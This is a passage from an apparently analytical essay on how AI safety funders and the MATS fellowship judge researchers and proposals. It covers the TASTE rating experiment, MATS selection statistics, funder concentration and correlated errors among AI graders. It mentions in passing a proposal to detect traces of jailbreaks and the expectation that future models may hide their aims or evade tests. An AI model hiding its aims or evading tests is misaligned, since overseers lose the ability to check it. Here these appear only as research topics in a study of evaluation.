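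Yudkowsky has since argued that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had badly mistaken beliefs about when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to be disastrous, and that these beliefs controlled funding. He set out to check this in an essay carried by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular). The 2016 review supports part of his complaint, since doubts about MIRI's agenda were a main reason for its smaller grant. But Open Philanthropy gave MIRI millions of dollars while it still doubted the value of the research, so disagreement didn't rule out support.

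### Selecting for execution or strategic judgment

Fellowships face a similar choice when they select newcomers. In November 2025, in the comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders*, MATS co-lead Ryan Kidd told critics that more and more mentors cared mainly about how well fellows could carry out research, usually in machine learning, and less about their knowledge of AI safety strategy. He considered this "a feature, not a bug". He argued that even the mentors one critic respected most seemed to think fellows could learn taste on the job.

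That critic, who hires for Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, agreed that people can often learn taste this way. But the critic expected MATS to face strong pressure to supply machine learning researchers, because AI companies have the most money and want to hire them, even though the field also needs people who can decide what to work on. The critic also thought that most MATS mentors who did good research didn't necessarily know what mattered most for the field. If so, fellows may not learn strategic judgment from them.

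Kidd pointed out that job placements, coding test scores and mentors' ratings of fellows had all risen consistently. The critic replied that ratings might have risen because MATS had recruited more mentors who valued machine learning skill, and wondered whether MATS could show how each mentor's ratings had changed. Those figures would help show whether later fellows were better or the mix of mentors had changed, although mentors can also become more generous over time.

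They also disagreed about competition. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, but competition had since become much stronger, and the critic worried that this would encourage people to tailor themselves to the selection process. Kidd bet that MATS fellows had more impact on average than participants in SPAR, a remote programme that accepts about three times as many people. The critic accepted this, but thought it showed only that MATS's selection was better than nothing.

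The critic also wanted fellows to care deeply about the risk of human extinction. Another commenter, who had mentored at MATS, was less convinced that this mattered for technical researchers and preferred people who wanted to understand how intelligence works. This mentor had found most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session shallow, and thought fellows had a career incentive to choose projects with visible results. For the latest group, the mentor had therefore chosen people who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking.

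Selecting applicants for their ability to execute research gives mentors less room to reward agreement. But a fellow who can run experiments and has no strong views about what to study will probably work on the mentor's problem, and so rely on the mentor's premises. The people who choose the mentors then make much of the judgment about worldviews. MATS accepted 27% of mentor applicants for its winter 2026 programme.

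## How alignment researchers rate proposals and applicants

Most of the evidence on grants, papers and hiring comes from outside alignment, but two datasets from 2026 cover alignment evaluators. In one, researchers rated short research proposals, and in the other, mentors chose fellows for MATS. Nobody recorded what these evaluators believed about alignment, so neither dataset measures viewpoint bias directly. However, they give some idea of how often alignment evaluators agree and what the applicants they choose have in common.

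### The TASTE experiment

Baig and colleagues created TASTE to test whether AI models can predict which safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. They first had to find out what researchers prefer, and the researchers often disagreed.

A language model wrote the proposals, starting from 93 project ideas that staff at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had pitched to fellows in an Anthropic programme. The model suggested questions that might have led to these ideas, then wrote new proposals to answer each question. AI graders picked the better ones, which left 45 questions with three proposals each.

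Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, rated the 135 proposals. Four of them read each set of three proposals and gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical language model output) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher). They also rated their confidence about each set as weak, medium or strong. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

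Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two people in the other pair. Those two had not heard the discussion, so it could not have persuaded them. Random scores would agree 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
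| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

The initial agreement of 53% is close enough to 50% that it could be due to chance. On a scale like the one on which PLOS ONE reviewers scored 0.19, it is 0.06. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for judgments that researchers still felt strongly confident about after discussion.

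The 68% is based on about 60 comparisons, roughly half of them from one researcher. That researcher's agreement with others barely changed, from 59% for all initial preferences to 62% for strongly confident ones after discussion. The rise from 59% to 68% among confident judgments could also be chance. Baig and colleagues think discussion added something, because averaging two partners' original scores gave only 57%.

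For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. Their summary on Anthropic's blog also gives a figure of 83%, which covers only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Agreement falls to about 70% without the pairs involving four proposals that appear especially often. One researcher provided about 40% of the preferred answers.

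Researchers can agree about a small number of clear cases, but this does little to help an applicant whose proposal is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. When researchers had weak or medium confidence, agreement was between 45% and 56% even when proposals were two points apart.

### Why the raters disagreed

Low agreement isn't by itself evidence of bias. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, plus four minutes to discuss each one. AI graders had already removed many weak proposals, and 72% of all scores were 2 or 3, so some of the differences between proposals may have been too small to judge reliably. In a separate comparison without a discussion stage, researchers preferred reworded versions of the human proposals to the model's proposals only about half the time. Baig and colleagues attribute this mostly to noise, because the researchers also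 agreed with each other only about half the time.

They recorded the discussions to find out what people disagreed about. A language model summarised the transcripts, listed the causes and assigned one main cause to each of 129 disagreements.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise or how future AI systems will behave | 23% |
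| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More careful reading or clearer writing might have prevented more than a quarter of the disagreements. Differences in worldview would mostly show up in the top two rows, which make up 44% of them. For example, someone who expects future models to hide their aims will expect less from a test that today's models can't evade. But the top row also includes narrower technical bets, such as whether a detector trained on one set of examples will work on another. People with the same worldview can disagree about those, so it is unclear how much of the 44% comes from worldviews.

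In one discussion, a researcher defended a proposal to check whether jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, leave detectable traces. The researcher saw it as the simplest first step, while the other participant thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal. The researcher eventually gave both proposals a 3, but the two never agreed on which was better. They understood the jailbreak proposal in much the same way but still disagreed about its value, as two evaluators might if one cared more about importance and the other about tractability.

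In the final 92 pairs, the researchers seem to have favoured novelty. They tended to prefer the proposal in each pair that five AI models rated as more novel (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) and less tractable (−0.29 to −0.42). The models' ratings of importance were only weakly related to the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Boudreau and colleagues reported the opposite, a penalty for novelty, but here AI models judged novelty and one researcher's taste strongly influenced the results.

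Baig and colleagues also showed the models examples of each researcher's earlier ratings. The models often based their predictions on the techniques a researcher had seemed to like, which should have worked well if researchers simply favoured certain methods. Yet with the examples, one model's accuracy rose from 59% to 66% while another's fell from 51% to 41%. The test is too small to rule out a preference for familiar methods, but it provides no evidence of a strong one.

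The ten researchers came from MATS and Constellation, a research centre, and between them they had also spent time in Anthropic's fellowship and at several other safety organisations. The proposals were even less varied. The model's instructions ruled out most interpretability work and required ideas to be useful to Anthropic, and the researchers had to score them as mentors in Anthropic's programme would. Nearly all the proposals assumed that experiments on current models are worth doing, and the study included no one like the mathematician in the opening example.

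TASTE shows that evaluators who work on similar problems in similar places can disagree almost as often as they would by chance. People with opposed worldviews might agree even less, but TASTE can't show this. A low score from one evaluator doesn't necessarily mean that they reject the applicant's agenda, because a colleague who shares their views might have scored the same proposal highly.

High agreement would not prove good judgment. The instructions were to give preferences that "an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with", so a researcher could feel strongly confident in an answer because most colleagues seemed likely to give it. Selecting confident judgments may therefore pick out popular opinions as well as correct ones.

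### How MATS chose fellows in 2026

A model wrote all the proposals in TASTE, so the researchers had no human authors to judge, whereas mentors at MATS choose people. An analysis of the MATS fellowship's selection, dated 10 May 2026, covers the summer 2026 cohort and several earlier ones. It has no named author and is not on MATS's website, though it appears to use the programme's internal records. An AI agent probably did much of the work, since the technical notes, for example in MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, refer to files that AI coding agents use. The written summaries contradict the tables in several places, and the tables are more reliable.

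About 2,200 people applied for the summer cohort. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, and for experimental research a model also graded each applicant's materials. The grades fed into a composite score from 0 to 4, weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. Applicants with high composite scores could then apply to streams, each made up of one or more mentors with a shared agenda. MATS chooses mentors partly on advisers' ratings, according to *MATS mentor selection*. Each stream drew up a ranked shortlist. Of the 791 applicants for experimental research who reached this stage, 147 made at least one shortlist.

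### Agreement with a reference ranking of risks

One part of the application comes close to measuring agreement. Applicants ranked a set of AI risks, and MATS scored them from 0 to 100 on how closely their order matched a reference order. If the reference order put a takeover by misaligned AI first and unemployment last, an applicant who put unemployment first would lose marks, however good their reasons.

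The share of applicants on a shortlist rose with each fifth of the theory-of-change score, and was about four times as high in the top fifth as in the bottom one. MATS attributes most of this gap to low scorers being more likely to drop out before any mentor saw them. The tables only partly support this. Across all applicants, someone on a shortlist scored higher than someone on none about 65% of the time. Among applicants for experimental research who reached the mentors, the figure was still 61%.

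Mentors needn't have looked at the score for this to happen. They may have noticed the same opinions in applicants' written answers, or noticed something else that tends to go with those opinions. There are at least four possibilities:

- **Knowledge.** Someone who has read the standard arguments will know which risks the field worries about most, and can give the expected order without believing it. MATS openly asks for such knowledge.
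- **Commitment.** People who want to prevent a catastrophe may rank catastrophic risks first. Other signs of commitment should then predict shortlisting too, but the number of kinds of safety activity an applicant had taken part in hardly did. The length of their involvement did slightly better. Both are crude measures, since three superficial courses can count for more than one serious project.
- **Research ability.** Better researchers may reach the reference order by thinking well about the risks.
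- **Agreement.** Mentors may prefer applicants who share their own priorities.

The third possibility can be partly tested. If the risk score were just another measure of research skill, it would add little to the composite. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the score raised the chance of ranking a shortlisted applicant above another applicant from about 68% to 70.5%. An equally strong predictor unrelated to the composite would be expected to add about as much. The score therefore seems to capture something other than the skills in the composite, although the gain is small enough to be chance.

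MATS could separate agreement from knowledge and commitment by asking mentors to rank the same risks. If mentors want knowledgeable or committed people, they should all prefer applicants whose rankings are close to the reference order. If they favour people like themselves, each mentor should prefer applicants whose rankings are close to the mentor's own, even where it departs from the reference. MATS already has the applicants' rankings, so it would only need the mentors'.

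Nearly half of the applicants in the top tier of the written test of research taste made a shortlist, compared with 28%, 21% and 12% in the tiers below. According to MATS, the test predicted shortlisting about as well as the composite did among the same people, yet the two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Mentors evidently value something that the composite misses. This could be taste, or a way of thinking that mentors share with whoever wrote the marking scheme. That person's influence may be growing, because for its winter 2027 cohort MATS assesses the taste and technical skill of applicants for experimental research before they can apply to any mentor.

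Applicants who did well on every measure were by far the most likely to be shortlisted. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counted the measures on which each applicant was above the median, out of five: the composite, a coding test, the risk score, the taste test and involvement in AI safety. Streams shortlisted 16 of the 24 applicants above the median on all five, and 8 of the 91 above it on none. Only applicants who took the taste test could be above the median on all five, and they were already more likely than the rest to be shortlisted.

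### Distant experience and different priorities

MATS also gave less credit for research experience in fields further from a stream's work. It multiplied an applicant's research-skills score by 1.0 if the experience was directly relevant, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. If two applicants both score 4 for research skills and 3 for everything else, the one with direct experience gets a composite of 3.5 and the one with distant experience gets 2.7. An applicant with direct experience and the same other scores would get 2.7 with a research-skills score of only 2.4.

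This discount is based on an applicant's field rather than their opinions, and there are good reasons for it. For example, someone who has already run experiments on language models will probably need less training. But people from distant fields are also less likely to have absorbed alignment researchers' views, so the discount may reduce the variety of worldviews among fellows even if no one judges applicants on their worldviews.

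MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* calls the multipliers "essentially optimal" because no alternative predicted shortlisting noticeably better. The alternatives for distant experience only went up to 0.7, so nobody tested removing the discount. The test also covered only applicants who had reached the mentors, after the discount had already lowered some people's scores. More fundamentally, it treats the mentors' choices as correct. If mentors undervalue outsiders, a discount that also undervalues them will predict the mentors' choices well.

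MATS reports that, over three cohorts, coding test scores predicted admission but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings of fellows. This may be partly because most fellows had done well on the test, which makes any link with their performance hard to see.

Mentors in different areas also valued different skills. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an applicant whose maths score was one standard deviation higher had about 3.2 times the odds of making an interpretability shortlist, other scores being equal. The same difference barely changed the odds in streams that test models for dangerous capabilities (0.9 times) or work on control and oversight (1.2 times). Better soft skills raised the odds by about 60% in control and oversight but lowered them by about a third in capability testing. These estimates are imprecise because few of the roughly 330 applicants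 in each area made a shortlist.

The work itself could explain much of this, because interpretability researchers often use linear algebra to analyse a model's internals. But interpretability mentors are probably good at maths themselves, and they may look for their own strengths in applicants, as Rivera's interviewers did. To tell these explanations apart, MATS would need to know whether fellows who are better at maths go on to do better interpretability research.

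In MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, the correlation between a stream's order of preference and the composite ranged from −0.60 to +0.88 across 25 streams. The low correlations may reflect chance rather than very unusual taste among mentors, because many streams ranked only five or six people. With five people, a purely random order would produce a correlation of at least 0.6 in one direction or the other about a third of the time.

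### One factor behind four mentor ratings

During the programme, mentors rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. The four ratings mostly rise and fall together, although a fellow could easily be an excellent programmer with little interest in AI risk. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* used principal component analysis, which looks for combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between people. A single factor explained 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% of the variance in four successive cohorts of 76 to 106 fellows.

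If the four ratings had been unrelated, each factor would have explained about 25% of the variance. The actual figures imply that the ratings had an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. All four contributed about equally to the main factor, though mission alignment contributed slightly less in three of the cohorts.

MATS describes this as a halo effect, in which one overall impression pulls ratings of separate qualities together. If so, a mentor who likes a fellow's views might also rate their execution higher, which would be viewpoint bias. But a mentor might instead assume that a fellow shares the mission because they admire the fellow's experiments, which would not be viewpoint bias.

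The common factor might also be real. Fellows who care about the mission may work harder and read more, and so become better at research. Some people are good at most parts of the job. Because the same mentor gives all four ratings, a high correlation between them fits either explanation.

Reviewers other than the mentors graded a research plan that each fellow wrote during the MATS programme. If mentors' ratings reflected broad ability, fellows with high ratings should usually have written better plans. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found correlations between the ratings and the grades of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts. This is weak evidence for the halo effect, because the reviewers may have graded the plans poorly, or some fellows may do good research despite planning it badly. The grades also had almost no relationship with later publications, so they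 may be a weaker measure than the mentors' ratings.

Applications don't predict mentors' ratings well, which suggests they show little of what mentors respond to during the programme. In MATS's analysis of three cohorts, information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in fellows' average ratings. These figures overstate how well applications predict ratings, because with between five and nine predictors and fewer than 70 fellows in each cohort, random numbers would have explained roughly 9%, 14% and 17%.

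Comparing applicants by type of referee gives a rough check on whether mentors lower their standards for insiders. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams shortlisted 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the rest. This exaggerates the difference, because many of the rest had left the process before giving any referees. If mentors had been accepting weaker people because of their connections, fellows with such a referee should have done worse later. In an earlier cohort, the 32 fellows with one did slightly better, with an average rating of 7.65 out of 10 compared with 7.31 for the other 54, according to MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*

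This is mildly reassuring, but the difference could be due to chance, and it compares average fellows, when a lower bar would show among the borderline ones. Mentors also gave the ratings, and two of the four ratings, for knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, favour people who already know the field. A mentor who was too generous to insiders when choosing them could be just as generous when rating them.

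The same problem affects claims about whether fellows are improving. Kidd had said that mentors' ratings rose consistently, but MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports averages of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 for four successive cohorts. Mentors may grade fellows against what they have come to expect, so the average could stay near 7 even if fellows got much better.

A halo effect would also limit what employers can learn from the standard evaluation MATS has suggested, which would score research taste separately. If mentors fill it in as they have filled in the existing ratings, a fellow who gets a high mark for execution will usually get one for taste too, whether or not the mentor has thought about the two separately.

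## Shared errors when a few funders judge most applicants

If one funder misjudges a researcher, the researcher can apply to another. How much this helps depends on how many other funders there are and whether they misjudge the same people.

### Who funds the work in 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the field's main philanthropic funders as of 1 November. Manifund is itself a small funder with a public platform for proposals. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and those expected for 2026 total about $1.85 billion.

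| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 2% |
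| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 1% |
| BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund and Manifund | 6 | 29 | 2% |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 1.2 | 4 | 0.2% |

These shares are estimates. Many of the amounts are guesses based on public statements, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. The list covers policy work and training as well as alignment research, and a few totals include other causes. For example, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that 86% of SFF's money that year went to AI. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion expected in 2026. On Manifund's figures, Coefficient's share of the total fell from about 72% to 54% in a year because other funders grew even faster.

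The table leaves out most spending by companies and governments, including the salaries of safety researchers at AI companies. NVIDIA has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and two of the philanthropic funders in the table. In the US, a joint programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year.

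New donors are arriving too. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to the GTR fund in September 2026, and many people expect employees of AI companies to give much more. But an earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) pointed out that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time.

There are also fewer donors than funders. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also provides $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn provides the other $34 million. Both men are backing Lightcone Commons, a new platform where donors choose evaluators to follow and split the cost of grants. A grantee's list of supporters can also hide how much of its money comes from one of them. The research group FAR.AI announced over $30 million from a "diverse group" of funders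 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, but Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* lists a single grant of $28.7 million from Coefficient.

Newcomers can't apply for most of this money. Manifund marks only six funders as open to general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund itself and the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund. Together they expect to give about $142 million, or 8% of the total. Coefficient takes applications for particular programmes but finds most of its grants through its own research.

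### How errors add up

Suppose four funders consider a promising researcher, and each has a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting the application. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four reject it is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If they share all their errors, the chance is 60%, because whenever one rejects the application, the others do too. If they share their errors half the time and judge independently otherwise, the chance is the average of the two, about 36%.

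Reducing shared errors can help more than adding funders. With ten funders who share their errors half the time, 30% of promising researchers still get nothing. A hundred funders would leave this figure at about 30%, because half the time they would all act as one funder with a 60% error rate. If the original four shared their errors only a quarter of the time, 25% would get nothing.

A similar limit applies when judges average their scores. Suppose k judges make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. Averaging k independent scores divides the variance of the error by k. With correlated errors, it divides the variance only by

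k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

When judges' errors are correlated, n judges count as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, where r is the correlation between any two judges' errors. If r is 0.6, five judges count as about 1.5 and twenty count as 1.6. Adding more judges can never raise the number above 1/r, which is about 1.7. If r is 0.2, five judges count as 2.8.

Nobody has measured r for alignment funders. It may be low for some decisions, since the safety researchers in the TASTE experiment agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance, and people who shared most of their errors would agree far more often. But TASTE covered almost entirely experimental work, so it couldn't detect a shared mistake about a whole agenda. Four funders might therefore give the graduate from the opening example close to four independent chances, but give the mathematician little more than one.

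Independent judgments also make it more likely that at least one funder will accept a bad project. Suppose each of the four funders has a 20% chance of wrongly accepting it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one funds it is 59%, compared with 20% if they all make the same errors. This added risk may be worth taking to find more good researchers when a bad project would only waste a small grant. It is harder to accept when the project could do serious harm, for example by helping to make dangerous AI systems more capable.

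### Why funders might make the same mistakes

Some people work for several funders. Oliver Habryka, who founded Lightcone Commons, has also helped distribute grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, both named as evaluators in SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, now also evaluate for Lightcone Commons. An evaluator who underrates an applicant at one funder will probably underrate them at the next.

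Advisers and staff overlap as well. The head of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences' safety programme, and that programme's former leader moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Funders have sometimes tried to reduce this. According to a statement copied by Longterm Wiki, the chair of the Long-Term Future Fund, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, planned to step down as the two organisations became more separate.

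The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, after years of making small grants to individuals and new projects. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's managers would distribute about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and other projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The rest would go to the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, whose head is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Applicants to all these funders may therefore face some of the same judges several times.

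Evaluators also read the same information. According to Habryka's launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, the platform imports applications from other funders, and its staff give each one several ratings of 1 to 5 stars before the evaluators read it. By default, evaluators can see each other's funding priorities. Sharing this information could help them notice a fraud or a serious flaw that one person would have missed. But medical evaluators in Lane and colleagues' study lowered their scores after seeing lower ones, so a few low ratings from the staff could affect everyone who reads the application afterwards.

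Time pressure makes it more tempting to rely on other people's opinions. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) reports that SFF's 2026 round had over 200 applications and that evaluators were supposed to spend about 30 hours on them, or about nine minutes each, although Mowshowitz spent longer.

Earlier grants can affect later ones. SFF guarantees an application a place in its main round if one of about 40 people with small budgets has already given the project a grant. According to Manifund, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received such a grant. An early grant is useful evidence, because someone looked at the project and chose to fund it. But it also gives the applicant time to produce results, and a rejected applicant may never get that time. If later funders mostly back people with early grants, one mistaken early decision can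 determine an applicant's career.

Applicants can make funders' errors more alike by adapting to what they think funders want. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether applicants should look at which kinds of projects effective altruists usually fund, or whether that would be gaming the system. Studying past grants is sensible if it helps an applicant find the right funder. But if researchers stop proposing ideas they expect every funder to dislike, the funders won't learn that they have missed anything.

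### When every funder follows the best adviser

If one adviser is known to have better judgment than the rest, each funder has a good reason to consult that adviser. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that decision-makers can be worse off when they all do this.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates, choosing in random order. Each firm can either rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than the firms, but it gives both of them the same ranking. If both use it, the firm that chooses second has to take the candidate it ranked second. If the firms make their own rankings, the second firm can still get its first choice whenever the two disagree about who is best.

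A small example shows what can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0, and the rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. The factor is 2 for the firms' own rankings and 2.2 for the algorithm's, so a firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm's does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

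| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, they average 6.19, compared with 6.21 if neither does. The slightly better ranking doesn't make up for the loss of an independent opinion. A much more accurate algorithm would make up for it, so the problem arises only when the algorithm's ranking is somewhat better than the firms' own.

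Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the firms are, such a case exists if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm that chooses after its rival must do better when the rival used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold for three candidates if evaluators' errors follow a bell curve. But in another standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference when the rankings are equally accurate, and it helps with some kinds of error and 15 candidates.

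The losses can also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the firms together lose about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on the losses in a similar hiring market and concluded that monoculture there didn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

Kleinberg and Raghavan think any decision-makers with highly correlated evaluations will miss "hidden gems", whether or not they use algorithms. Unlike the firms, two alignment funders can support the same researcher, and they may disagree about what makes research valuable. The result still gives funders a reason to be careful about all consulting the same respected person, even if that person has the best judgment. The overall loss might be small, but a researcher whom that person underrates could lose every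 chance of funding.

### AI graders

A second AI model may not give a funder an independent opinion, even if it comes from a different company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors tended to be more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

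Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so errors don't explain the whole difference.

Applying widely also helped less when firms shared a model. Applicants who sent 30 applications instead of one were about seven times as likely to get a job if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if all the firms used the same model. Sharing a model therefore reduces the advantage of people who have time to apply everywhere, but someone who gets too low a score from the model gains little by applying to more firms.

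Among the simulated markets that used AI, firms hired the best people when they used each AI company's latest model. These models made more similar errors than a random selection of models did, but they were accurate enough to make up for it. A funder would therefore be unwise to choose an inaccurate grader just because its mistakes are unusual.

The models in these tests are now old, but newer ones still share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of AI judge, including with the companies' more advanced versions. The study could not separate the effects of similar training from those of unclear instructions or disagreement among the human raters. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) suggests that training meant to improve models' decisions may also make different models' hiring biases more alike, particularly biases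 about age.

Evaluators in AI alignment already use AI tools. A language model screens applicants to MATS, SFF's evaluators had AI tools in 2026, and Lightcone Commons gives its evaluators an AI budget to spend as they like. Human evaluators can overrule a model's assessment of an application only if they read the application.

### Complaints about the funders, and their replies

Critics within AI safety complain that the field's grantmakers are too similar. One looked up the careers of grantmakers at five large funders and found almost nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism. He or she also estimated that these teams had four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate, and suspected that this made them favour policy research over advocacy. This critic was not neutral, having run an advocacy group that depended on such funders. Similar careers don't prove that people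 make similar errors, but they are a reason to check whether they do.

The same critic objected that funders judged most policy grants without written criteria. In an earlier job, the critic had scored homelessness services on a published form that gave up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as promised. Such a form makes it harder for evaluators to reward a proposal just because they like it. But evaluators can't count progress towards aligning superintelligence the way they can count apartments. Written criteria could even make errors more correlated if every funder adopted the same ones. Lightcone Commons deliberately doesn't require its evaluators to use a scoring form.

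A dispute about funding political advocacy shows how much one donor's preferences can matter. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, had told Open Philanthropy that it wasn't the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. A critic argued that this discouraged people from starting such projects, because Good Ventures provided about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. An Open Philanthropy employee disputed that figure and said the organisation regularly recommended such projects to other donors. The employee thought promising projects were scarcer than money for them, and added that colleagues often disagreed about which grants were good enough.

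Coefficient has since become less dependent on Good Ventures. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. It directed a little over $1 billion in total across all causes, so Good Ventures probably provided around four-fifths.

SFF has also said publicly what it won't support, including work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In October 2026 it withdrew a recommended grant to John Wentworth, citing public statements that it considered contrary to its values. The stated reason was unrelated to research taste, but because SFF's donors give through a single process, an applicant it turns down can lose more than one donor at once.

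SFF defends itself against the charge of uniformity by saying that its group of evaluators changes regularly and can support projects outside its donors' priorities, according to a copy of its website on Longterm Wiki. Habryka makes a similar case for Lightcone Commons, where evaluators with opposed worldviews can recommend grants and nobody can veto a grant, so an applicant needs only one enthusiastic evaluator with enough money to allocate. But Habryka personally selects most of the evaluators. Donors then choose whose advice to follow, so a donor can still give all their money to evaluators who share their worldview.

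Funders can also turn people down without misjudging them. Coefficient expects to keep rejecting some good proposals because it wants to concentrate on its most important bets. An applicant rejected by four funders therefore can't assume that all four thought the work was bad, since they may have had other priorities.

### The case for a large, opinionated funder

A broad panel tends to reject work that only a minority of experts like. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 20% chance of liking an unusual project, independently of the others. A panel that needs three votes will fund it 6% of the time, while a single evaluator deciding alone will fund it 20% of the time. Open Philanthropy, for example, made grants to MIRI even though most of its advisers doubted the research.

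Coefficient now gives its grantmakers a lot of freedom. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. It also gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is more than SFF and Lightcone Commons together expect to give in 2026, so a field with only small funders would struggle to make a grant that large. These grants are better evidence that Coefficient can give quickly and on a large scale than that it will back unpopular people. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so a panel might well have supported him too.

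Most of this is an argument for letting individuals make decisions, which doesn't require most of the money to come from one place. If the five evaluators in the example each had their own budget, the chance that at least one would fund the unusual project would be 67%. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that early-stage work needs many more funders and evaluators, because most projects will achieve little and a few may achieve a great deal. Mowshowitz worries that new donors will instead give through large, cautious organisations that "make correlated mistakes". Mowshowitz has a financial interest in the alternative as an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, where evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct.

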